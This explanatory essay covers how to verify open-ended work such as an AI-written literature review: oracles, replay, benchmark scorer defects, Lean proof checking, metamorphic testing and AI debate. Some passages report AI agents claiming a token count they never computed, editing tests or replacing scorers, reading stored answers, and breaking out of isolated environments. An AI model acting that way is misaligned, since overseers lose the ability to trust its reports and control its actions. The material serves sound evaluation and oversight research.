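# Verifying open-ended work that has no answer key

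## Verification, oracles and open-ended work

Verification means checking whether a finished piece of work is right. Sometimes a machine can do this. A programmer can rerun a test suite, and a mathematician can run a proof through a proof checker, a program that confirms every logical step. Most professional and scientific work can't be checked this way because it is *open-ended*. A research plan or a bridge design, for example, can take many acceptable forms, and there is no answer key to compare it with. People have always had to judge such work by reading it, which was manageable when writing it took much longer than reading it, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write it in minutes.

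Suppose a health authority wants to know whether to pay for exercise classes that might prevent falls among older people, and it asks an AI system for a literature review. The review contains 300 factual claims about published studies, one table that pools data from several trials into an average effect, and one recommendation, which is to fund the classes. The authority has to decide how far to rely on the review.

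### Basic terms

An *oracle* is any procedure that people trust to decide whether a result is right. William Howden introduced the term in software testing in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the field, defines a test oracle as a function that takes a record of what a tester did to a program and how the program responded, and returns true or false. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises leap years and answers "no" for 1900. To confirm that answer, the tester must know that century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400. In the falls review, a script that recomputes the average effect from the trial data is an oracle for the table.

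*Replay* means running a recorded result through the oracle again, independently of whoever produced it, as when a second analyst reruns the first analyst's script on a clean computer. A replay can start at different points. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), a method for turning equipment logs into tests for AI systems, distinguishes between repeating the choice of test items, recomputing the right answers from the source data, and rescoring stored transcripts.

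*Ground truth* is the correct verdict, whether or not anyone can obtain it. The claim that the classes reduced falls by a fifth is true or false even if nobody ever counts the falls. Barr and colleagues treat ground truth as an imaginary oracle *G* that always gives the right answer, and say that nobody can know it outside trivial cases. It is still useful for defining a good checker. A *checker* is the person, model or program that gives the verdict. Let *D(a)* mean that the checker accepts a piece of work *a*, and *G(a)* mean that *a* is in fact right. The checker is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, so that *D(a)* implies *G(a)*, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right, so that *G(a)* implies *D(a)*.

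Real checkers accept some bad work and reject some good work, and two percentages measure how well they do. *Sensitivity* is the share of good work that a checker accepts, and *specificity* is the share of bad work that it rejects. Suppose a review makes 300 claims, of which 270 are right and 30 are wrong. A checker who accepts 243 of the right claims and rejects 24 of the wrong ones has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and gives the correct verdict on 267 claims. A checker who approves everything without reading gives the correct verdict on 270, so ranking the two by accuracy alone would favor the second, who rejects none of the wrong claims.

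The last pair of terms is *integrity* and *quality*. A result has integrity if it was produced and scored as claimed, and quality if it is right or good. The review's table has integrity if the AI system computed it from the trial data, and quality if the average is a sound estimate of what the classes do. A result can have one without the other. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of AI coding agents working under tight security rules, describes a task that required downloading a dataset and counting its tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. In one run the server refused the download and the log contained no successful count, yet the agent gave the exact number and the official scoring program passed it. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark that replays AI reproductions of published experiments, describes the opposite failure, in which a simulation runs properly and gives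 plausible numbers but models the wrong physical system. Replay mostly tests integrity. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026), a paper about how benchmark scores depend on the rule for extracting answers, comes with a program that recomputes every number in the manuscript. The paper says that a pass shows the manuscript matches the stored results, which could themselves be wrong.

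### Which parts of the review have an oracle

The table has an oracle, provided the authority has the data and a full description of the method. That oracle covers the arithmetic but not the decision to pool those particular trials.

The review's 300 claims vary in how hard they are to verify. This is consistent with *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of how readily language models give in to a user's pressure, which treats the difficulty of verification as a property of each claim rather than of the whole task. "The trial enrolled 412 people" has a near-oracle, since anyone with the cited paper can look it up. Checking "The trial was well conducted" requires judging the trial's methods. Checking "No trial has reported an injury" requires searching the entire literature, and the recommendation has no oracle at all.

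Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a formal version of this sorting. Let *H(Y)* be the uncertainty about the right output *Y* before anyone has seen the input, and *I(X;Y)* the part of that uncertainty which the input *X* removes. The ratio *R\** = *I(X;Y)* / *H(Y)* equals 1 when the input settles everything. Any shortfall has two components:

1 − *R\** = δ<sub>r</sub> + δ<sub>u</sub>

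Here δ<sub>r</sub> is uncertainty that more information would remove, and δ<sub>u</sub> is uncertainty that no information would remove, because the answer depends on taste or values. Arithmetic and formal proofs have neither, and Majumdar calls them fully verifiable. Factual questions and medical diagnoses have only δ<sub>r</sub> and are "ideally verifiable", because the missing facts would settle them. Creative writing and open-ended advice have some δ<sub>u</sub> and are unverifiable. Roughly, the table is fully verifiable, the claims are ideally verifiable, and the recommendation is unverifiable.

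The scheme leaves out cost and time, so a diagnosis that only an autopsy could confirm still counts as ideally verifiable. It also makes the recommendation to "fund the classes" seem harder to check than it is. A checker who cannot certify that this is the best advice can still reject it if it contradicts the review's own table.

### Why work resists checking

Tasks that people label "hard to verify" present at least five different obstacles, and a method that helps with one obstacle may do nothing for another.

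Checking may take too much time. At ten minutes a claim, the review's 300 claims would take a reader 50 hours. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of extracting one number from each of a million PDF files. To check an answer, someone must open the file, find the table and read off the number, which repeats the original task. A second reading adds information whenever the two readers make different mistakes, which is why clinical trials often have two people enter the same data. The post therefore seems to go too far in calling it circular to have a second model check the first when checking is nearly as hard as doing the task. The value of the second check depends on how often both models go wrong in the same place.

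Sometimes the outcome comes late. If the authority funds the classes, it will have a count of falls in two or three years, but it still won't know how many people would have fallen without the classes. Waiting for the outcome can also be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a drug to patients is the most informative test of it but could kill someone, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what happens in a body. The note adds that some vague tasks do eventually produce a measurable result. For example, a document on company culture is hard to grade, but its effect may show up in profits.

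Experts may disagree on the standard for judging a piece of work. One adviser would fund classes to prevent hip fractures if they prevented a single fracture a year, while another would compare them with everything else the money could buy, and more data will not reconcile the two. Such disagreements occur even in software, where a specification might be expected to resolve them. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume a single true oracle for a software system, because engineers may disagree about what behaviour is correct. The paper still assumes agreement so that its definitions work, which suggests that it is difficult to do without that assumption.

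Some claims cover all cases, such as "No trial has reported an injury." A single counterexample disproves this claim, but no number of injury-free trials proves it. Ordinary work often contains such claims implicitly. A literature review, for example, implies that it has left out nothing important, so all 300 of its stated claims could be accurate while the four trials that found no benefit are missing.

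Finally, the producer may be optimising against the checker. If a developer generates a thousand drafts and keeps the ones a reviewer approves, or trains the AI system on those approvals, the errors that survive are the ones this reviewer tends to miss. The reviewer's record of catching honest mistakes then becomes a poor guide to how well they will catch the remaining errors. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

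A task's difficulty can also change as models improve. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave 12 language models from a three-year span the same job, reproducing one published machine-learning experiment, and scored each attempt against 14 requirements. Judged as pass or fail, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that it would have been almost impossible to distinguish between them, and the task would have looked unverifiable for that reason alone. However, someone could write down the requirements for that experiment, whereas better attempts at the recommendation would not produce an agreed list.

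### Wei's conditions for easy verification

The best-known attempt to define what makes a task easy to verify is AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are far easier to check than to do. Others, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much effort to check as to do. Some are harder to check than to do. For example, proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but testing it would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He breaks verifiability into five conditions, which the parts of the falls review meet to very different degrees.

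| Wei's condition | The table | A claim about a cited study | The recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, once the method is fixed | Mostly | No |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | Minutes, if the paper is to hand | Years, if ever |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | With many readers, or a model | No |
| The verdict tracks real quality closely | For the arithmetic | Fairly well | Unknown |
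| Solutions can be ranked by degree | By size of error | By the share of claims that are right | Only by opinion |

An easily checked puzzle, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, meets all five conditions, and Wei expected AI to solve any solvable problem of that kind within a few years. Wei also notes that preparation can make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest and good test cases do for a programming exercise. For the review, the equivalent would be a page reference and a quoted passage beside each claim, which might cut checking time from ten minutes to one.

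Wei supports the law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This pattern is partly due to how test-writers select tasks. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for test-writers, advises them to reject any task with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun", and to keep only tasks that a program can check almost without error. If they follow that advice, the record of solved benchmarks is weak evidence about work like the recommendation.

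The fourth condition, low noise, can also be harder to check than it seems. To know that a verdict tracks quality, someone must have measured quality in another way. This is easy for the table, but for the recommendation, measuring quality is the original problem.

### Wentworth's argument

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues against the idea, which Wei's examples encourage, that checking is normally easier than doing. Wentworth says people who hold this idea usually have in mind the problems that computer scientists call NP, which is by definition roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Their intuition therefore amounts to saying that verification is easier than generation where verification is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running.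 Writing such a program is trivial, but no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

Several replies on the same page object that the example leaves out the producer's ability to supply evidence along with the work and the checker's ability to send back anything too hard to follow. One commenter's example illustrates this objection, though the commenter offered it in Wentworth's support. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming that a given large number is the product of exactly two primes is very hard. If the producer hands over the two primes, the check becomes easy. Another reply argues that in everyday life reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that delegation needs only a "meaningful probability" of catching a fraud.

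The reply is that reviewing looks easy because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. The two sides are partly arguing about different standards. If the health authority wants a fair chance of noticing a bad review, everyday experience suggests it can get one. If it wants assurance that no serious flaw remains, it has to rule out every such flaw, which no short piece of evidence can do, and the producer may have been optimising against it. A critic who finds an omitted trial can show it to the authority in a minute, but the AI system has no equally quick way to show that no trials were omitted. A log of its searches would help only to the extent that the searches were good.

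Participants in the thread did not resolve whether there are serious flaws that a competent person would fail to recognise even after someone pointed them out. A sceptic argues that people would mostly not notice such flaws even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. An optimist replies that people can look for them, and reports that entries to a contest for deceptively written code are fairly easy to understand once explained. The question matters for any method that relies on one AI system to criticise another.

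### Testing the checker

Four methods remain when there is no oracle. In *expert review*, people who know the field read and judge the work. *Sampling* means checking a random part of the work thoroughly to estimate the error rate in the rest. A *model judge* is a language model that grades the work, often against a list of criteria. An *audit trail* is a record of the steps, sources and tools behind the work, kept for others to inspect.

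The names describe how a verdict is reached but give no reason to trust it. Mughal and Bilal make this point about model judges in software testing. They propose asking what one would cite to defend the verdict, which might be a written specification, a separate program that does the same job, or only what the model learned in training. In just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed, the verdict rested on no specification.

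Someone therefore has to test the checker, which is difficult. Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires a batch of work whose correct verdicts are already known, and for open-ended work they are not. A better expert could supply verdicts, but then someone would have to test that expert. Researchers have found six ways around this problem, each with a limitation. Some prove mathematically that a weak checker will reach the right verdict under stated conditions, which helps to the extent that those conditions hold in practice. Others use questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the checker does not, and must then argue that the results carry over to questions nobody can answer. Many studies measure how often checkers agree, although two checkers can make the same mistake. In training experiments, researchers reward a model for pleasing a judge and track whether the work improves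 as the judge's approval rises, which requires a separate measure of the work. Other researchers examine records to see whether the steps behind a result took place as described, which is mainly a test of integrity. The last method is to study real cases in which an institution accepted AI-made work and errors later came to light. These cases were not staged, but they can include only the errors that somebody eventually found.

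## What recomputing a result can and cannot settle

An independent check that takes little effort has to meet four conditions. The inputs must be fixed, so that the second run starts from the same data as the first. The scorer must give the same verdict every time, or vary by a known amount. The producer must be unable to alter whatever the result is checked against. Checking must take much less effort than doing the work. A check of the table in the falls review meets all four if the health authority holds its own copy of the trial data and runs its own script.

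### Freivalds' test

The standard example of a check that takes less work than recomputing the result is a test for matrix products that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. Suppose a producer claims that *AB* = *C*, where *A*, *B* and *C* are square grids of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns. Recomputing *AB* in the ordinary way takes about *n*³ multiplications, or a billion when *n* is 1,000. Freivalds' checker instead picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones, computes *Br* and then *A*(*Br*), and compares the result with *Cr*. That takes about 3*n*² multiplications, or three million.

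If *C* is right, the two results always match. If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* has at least one nonzero entry *d*, in row *i* and column *j*. The check misses the error only if every entry of *Dr* is zero. Entry *i* of *Dr* equals *d* × *r<sub>j</sub>* plus terms that do not depend on *r<sub>j</sub>*. With those terms fixed, changing *r<sub>j</sub>* from 0 to 1 changes the entry by *d*, so at most one of the two values makes it zero. A wrong product therefore passes one trial with probability at most 1/2.

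For example, the product of the matrices (1 2; 3 4) and (5 6; 7 8) is (19 22; 43 50). If the producer writes 51 instead of 50, a check that multiplies by a random column of 0s and 1s misses the error with (0, 0) and (1, 0) but catches it with (0, 1) and (1, 1), so it has a one-in-two chance of catching the error.

A correct product always passes the test, while a wrong one passes twenty independent trials with probability at most 1/2<sup>20</sup>, which is less than one in a million. When *n* is 1,000, the trials take about 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the number needed to redo the work. The bound holds for both accidental and deliberate errors, provided that the producer cannot predict *r*. A producer who knew *r* in advance could construct a wrong *C* that passes.

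Few oracles come with a guarantee like this. For example, nobody can derive the probability that a test suite will miss a bug, so people have to measure it by experiment.

### Testing the oracle

Benchmark designers often leave the scoring program untested because it defines what counts as success. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) tested τ-bench's scoring program. In τ-bench, AI agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and the program mainly compares the database the agent leaves behind with the one a reference solution would produce.

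Chen wrote eight checks for a scoring program. Five test for side effects. For example, scoring must not change the database, and the order in which runs are scored must not affect the verdicts. The other three use known answers: an agent that does nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and so must an acceptable alternative spelling of a required reply. Chen deliberately broke the program in seven ways, such as making it pass everything, and tried 21 variants of these defects on three sets of tasks. In 57 of the 63 combinations, the broken program behaved measurably differently from the working one, and the checks caught 54 of those. All three misses involved a variant that hid the program's internal errors. Because Chen wrote both the defects and the checks, this figure does not estimate how many unknown defects the checks would find. In a follow-up, none of the checks detected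 that the program accepts a wrong number that contains the right one.

The original program also had a defect, which others had already reported. To work out the expected result, it ran the reference solution in the agent's database and never restored the previous contents. This did not affect τ-bench's own score, because the program recorded the agent's database first. But Chen's software rescored each run after it had ended, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work.

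To correct the scores, Chen took the recorded actions from 4,320 runs and replayed them on clean databases. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and the top-scoring agent dropped to third out of four. The replay was informative because it started from the agents' actions, whereas rerunning the scoring program on the altered databases would have reproduced the wrong figure. The approach failed on a second benchmark, where outside software could not reconstruct the reference result from the logs and Chen could not run a valid test.

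### Deciding what has to match

Anyone who replays recorded actions must also decide which differences matter. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied this in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps that AI agents operate by writing code. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of a 2024 agent and replayed each one four times, twice with the declared settings and twice with those settings while also resetting the random-number generator before every step. They counted a run as reproduced only if both repetitions matched the archive.

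| What had to match | Runs reproduced with declared settings | Runs reproduced with the generator reset |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

With the declared settings, 59% or 99% of runs replay successfully, depending on the standard. Of the 29 runs that failed the strictest standard, 25 had only a trivial mismatch, a different login expiry time in the printed text.

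However, the loosest standard can miss real differences. In four runs, the output and verdict matched but the database contents differed. In another, the databases matched too, but their contents diverged after Liu and Lu sent the same password-reset request to both copies, because the two random-number generators were in different states. Such differences would not matter to someone who only wants to confirm that the run failed, but they could matter to someone who wants to know whether a different action at step 40 would have made it succeed. The study covers only failed runs on one old version of AppWorld, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere.

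The health authority faces a small version of this choice. If the review reports that the classes reduced falls by 20% and the second analyst gets 19.8%, the authority needs to have decided beforehand whether that counts as a match.

### Keeping the producer away from the oracle

A program that tests code usually has to run it, which gives the code a chance to interfere with the test. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which AI agents edited the tests, replaced the scoring program or read answers that the scorer had already computed. Its remedy, SplitBench, has the agent work in one isolated environment, then moves the agent's files to a fresh one for testing. The test environment contains no expected answers. It runs the agent's code on each input and sends the output to a separate program, which holds the answers and decides whether the code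 passes. The code cannot reach that program. Even code that takes over the whole test environment cannot pass by reporting success, because the verdict depends on the output.

Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert two existing coding benchmarks to this design. The agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks, at a median cost of about $10 each. When the original graders and SplitBench scored the same work, they agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons, so the separation rarely changed the verdict on ordinary attempts. The converting agents also wrote 429 attempts at tampering, of which the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none.

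The researchers then told an AI agent to pass each task without solving it, and gave it all the grading code but not the answers. SplitBench rejected 126 of the agent's 168 completed attempts. Of the other 42, 33 exploited weak tests in the original benchmarks, such as one that accepts any file containing the right number, no matter how many wrong numbers it also contains. Five relied on answers that were already public, three faked the required feature, and one exploited a mistake in the conversion. None passed because of a flaw in SplitBench itself. Across this round and a second one in which the agent had less information, the researchers found weak tests in at least 34 of the 180 tasks.

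SplitBench therefore protects integrity much better than quality, though its protection has gaps. It assumes that the environments stay isolated from each other, but AI agents have broken out of such environments before. In 87 of the tasks, it still relies on the original test program's report of whether older features work, which a dishonest agent could forge.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

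The most impressive recomputation to date concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Nobody could read a proof of that length in a day, but a day was enough for the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), to certify it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

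The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was judged by four criteria: the formal statement must express the hypothesis, the code must compile, it must prove that exact statement, and the proof must be valid. Computers can settle all of these except the first. Sutherland (2026) published the logs of one set of checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The fastest proof checker checked about 1.5 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another checker, written by different people, took 28 minutes on 80 threads. The logs also show that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

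The proof is unusually easy to check. Anyone can download the same file, and the checkers are deterministic and take minutes. They read an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original could not affect them.

A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, reports that AI systems found several bugs in Lean's own checker during 2026, and that Lean now ships with four additional checkers in response. The hope is that a bug in one checker will be absent from the others, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. Breitner's own checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, as long as standard set theory is consistent. The software that turns its code into a running program could still contain a bug, so there is also a version in another programming language. A false proof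 would get through only if all of these checkers failed on the same file.

### What people still have to read

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can show that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is wrong, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because the proof would pass every check.

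For the Riemann hypothesis, there are only about twenty lines to read, including four related theorems, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that goes through the formal statement clause by clause. In words, the main statement is that if zeta is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Even this takes some expertise to check. Zeta has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns zeta a value of about −0.977 there. The first formal version of the hypothesis did not exclude *s* = 1, and two mathematicians pointed out the problem. If that arbitrary value had been zero, the first version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, reported a formal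 statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have tailored the statement to fit the proof. The release used its own wording for the related theorems about other functions, so those need more careful reading.

Other formal proofs leave the reader much more to check. Xena's post discusses a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. The post also discusses the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 of which came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw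 only that the code had passed could easily assume so.

Checking a proof may also make mathematicians sure of a theorem well before they can explain why it is true. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the result on separate computers and began writing a guide for human readers. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long, and its central inequality still depends on thirteen hypotheses that the draft does not prove.

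### How independent a replay is

Replays differ in how much they share with the original run. *EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that searches for new algorithms and mathematical results, and sets rules for confirming what it finds. The system freezes its chosen result before the final replay so that the outcome cannot influence the choice. Otherwise, it could see the outcome and try again, which would be optimising against the checker. The paper also distinguishes rerunning the same checker from writing a new one that reconstructs what the result is supposed to mean.

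Recomputing a result can reveal different kinds of error, depending on how much of the original run is changed. Rerunning the same checker on the same inputs exposes a false report or a corrupted file. Using new inputs exposes a result that fits only the data used in the search, and writing a new checker exposes bugs in the old one. But if the specification is wrong, a result that meets it will pass all of these checks.

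Guo and colleagues tested whether gains on AlgoTune, a set of algorithm-improvement tasks, held up on new inputs. During the search, the EPOCH system scored 0.65 on average, against 0.53 for the best of four rivals. The researchers then reran the final programs for seven of the tasks on 32 unused inputs each. EPOCH's average lead over that rival was only 0.04, although the two comparisons cover different sets of tasks. One task that had produced some of EPOCH's largest gains during the search now counted against it, which the search scores alone would not have shown.

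### What a passed test leaves out

Test suites can reject correct solutions and accept incomplete ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 programming tasks. The best models' pass rate on it had risen from 23% to 80% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five software engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the instructions. Others barely tested the requested feature, so incomplete solutions could pass; the engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use SWE-Bench Pro.

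Even sound tests cover only part of what makes software acceptable. A study published in March 2026 compared the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark built from real bug reports, with the judgement of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, by five AI models and 47 by human programmers. Nearly all the AI patches had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told which patches came from AI, and decided whether they would accept each one.

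The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already adopted all of them. Experts often disagree, so a rejection does not prove that a patch is bad. To allow for this, the researchers divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Overall, the researchers estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

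Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Rerunning the tests would not have revealed any of these problems, since the patches had already passed them.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The study covers three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and the maintainers could not run their usual automated checks. They may also have recognised some of the human patches. The AI models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The researchers also found that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but this difference largely disappeared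 among models that had been the best available on release.

### Dividing the falls review

In the falls review, the authority can separate the parts that a program can check from those that need a reader.

| Part of the review | What a program can check | What a reader still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| References | Each cited paper exists, and its title, authors and date are right | Whether the review leaves out important papers |
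| Quotations | Each quoted passage appears in the cited paper | Whether the passage supports the claim |
| Table | The trial data give the reported average | Whether the trials are sound and similar enough to pool |
| Recommendation | Its figures match the table | Whether to fund the classes |

The authority should obtain the papers and trial data itself, because an AI system that supplied both the quotations and the source documents would control both sides of the comparison. It also needs a third verdict besides pass and fail. EPOCH's checks can return "unresolved", which does not count as a pass, and the authority can apply the same rule when it cannot obtain a paper. Suppose every claim comes with a quotation, and the program matches 280 of the 300, finds 8 that do not appear in the cited paper, and cannot obtain the papers for the other 12. The authority can send the 8 back at once and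 set the 12 aside. At a minute each, a reader can check the remaining 280 in under five hours, instead of the original 50.

Those five hours are still necessary. A genuine quotation can mislead if the paragraph it comes from goes on to reach the opposite conclusion. If the developer trains the AI system to pass the quotation check, invented quotations will become rare, but misleading ones may not. No single passage could support the claim that no trial has reported an injury.

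## Theories of how a weak checker can test work it could not do

After a program has recomputed the table and matched the quotations, the health authority still has to judge whether the trials are sound and whether to fund the classes. Its staff could not have written the review, and there is no oracle for these questions. Computer scientists and economists have developed several theories of what such a checker can find out. Metamorphic testing checks a producer's outputs for contradictions with each other. Debate gives a second AI system a reason to find errors, so the checker only has to settle one small disagreement. Peer prediction scores each report by how well it helps predict other reports.

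### Testing without an oracle

In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if the oracle exists in theory but is too hard to use in practice. Many useful programs fit this definition because people often write programs to find answers they don't know. One remedy is to have a second team write a program for the same job and compare the outputs, though both teams may make the same mistake.

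Metamorphic testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998, needs only one program. The tester looks for a *metamorphic relation*, a rule that connects the right outputs for different inputs. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between any two towns on a map of a thousand towns joined by two-way roads. A tester who cannot find the shortest route still knows that its length from A to B must equal its length from B to A. If the program gives 214 km in one direction and 219 km in the other, at least one answer is wrong.

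A correct program always satisfies a valid relation, so the check is complete in the sense defined earlier. It isn't sound, because a program that answers "0 km" to every question also passes. Lengthening every road out of A by 10 km should add exactly 10 km to every route that starts there, and checking this second relation catches that program. But a program that overstates every distance by 5 km satisfies both relations. Adding more relations rules out more kinds of error but doesn't prove the answers right.

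For the literature review, the authority could give the AI system the same papers in a different order. The average effect and the recommendation should not change. If the system recommends funding the classes in one order but not the other, its recommendation depends on something irrelevant, and the authority has learned this without knowing which recommendation is right. A language model's output also varies from run to run, so the authority should first repeat the original order several times to see how often the recommendation changes by chance.

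Relations for open-ended work can be harder to get right than they look. For example, adding a trial with an unusually large benefit to a review can lower the average benefit. This cannot happen if each trial keeps a fixed weight, but many reviews use a random-effects average, in which greater disagreement among the trials makes their weights more equal. An outlying trial can then shift weight from one large trial to many small ones that found little benefit. An authority that assumed the average could never fall would reject a correct calculation.

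The method also misses any error that the producer makes every time. A system that always omits the four trials that found no benefit will give the same misleading average in any order.

### How debate narrows a dispute

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The researchers hope that a lie is easier to refute than to maintain, because the honest side can point the judge to the exact flaw in it.

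Suppose one trial in the review has 1,024 participants, and a debater called Alice reports the total number of falls. She started at zero and added the participants' records one at a time, which took 1,024 steps. Her opponent, Bob, says the total is wrong. The judge has no time to redo the sum, so Alice must state the running total at the halfway point. If Bob disputes that figure, the debate moves to the first half of the records, and if he accepts it, the debate moves to the second half. They then repeat this on the remaining half. If Alice's error is at record 700, the debate goes as follows.

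| Halving | Alice states the total after record | Bob's reply | Records still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Accepts | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Disputes | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Accepts | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | Disputes | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | Accepts | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | Accepts | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | Accepts | 697 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | Disputes | 697 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | Accepts | 699 to 700 |
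| 10 | 699 | Accepts | 700 |

Both sides now agree the total after record 699 was 418. Alice says it was 421 after record 700. The judge looks up that one record, finds two falls, and rules for Bob.

This works because Bob can always keep the dispute on a stretch that starts with a right total and ends with a wrong one. He picks the first half if Alice's midpoint is wrong and the second half if it is right. After ten halvings the stretch is a single step, which must contain an error. If Alice's total is right and she answers honestly throughout, every step is correct and Bob has no error to show the judge. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one halving, so a dispute over a billion steps takes about thirty halvings.

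Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved a formal version of this idea. They assumed that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge can do only a polynomial amount of work, which means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Under these assumptions, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who receives a single written proof and hears no opponent can settle only the problems in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

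### What the honest debater has to know

A computation that uses little memory can run longer than the age of the universe. To debate it honestly, Alice would have to know its state at the halfway point, which no real AI system could work out. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, which limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. In this version, an honest debater who takes a polynomial number of steps can win even against an opponent with exponentially more computing power.

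Suppose a procedure for reaching the recommendation requires a person's judgement on each of the review's 300 claims. Alice predicts all 300 judgements and writes out the whole procedure. Bob points to one prediction he thinks is wrong, and a person then judges only that claim. Alice must be able to complete the full procedure herself, so the method applies only when the whole argument is short enough to write down. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems the method can solve as a more limited class than those in the original theorem.

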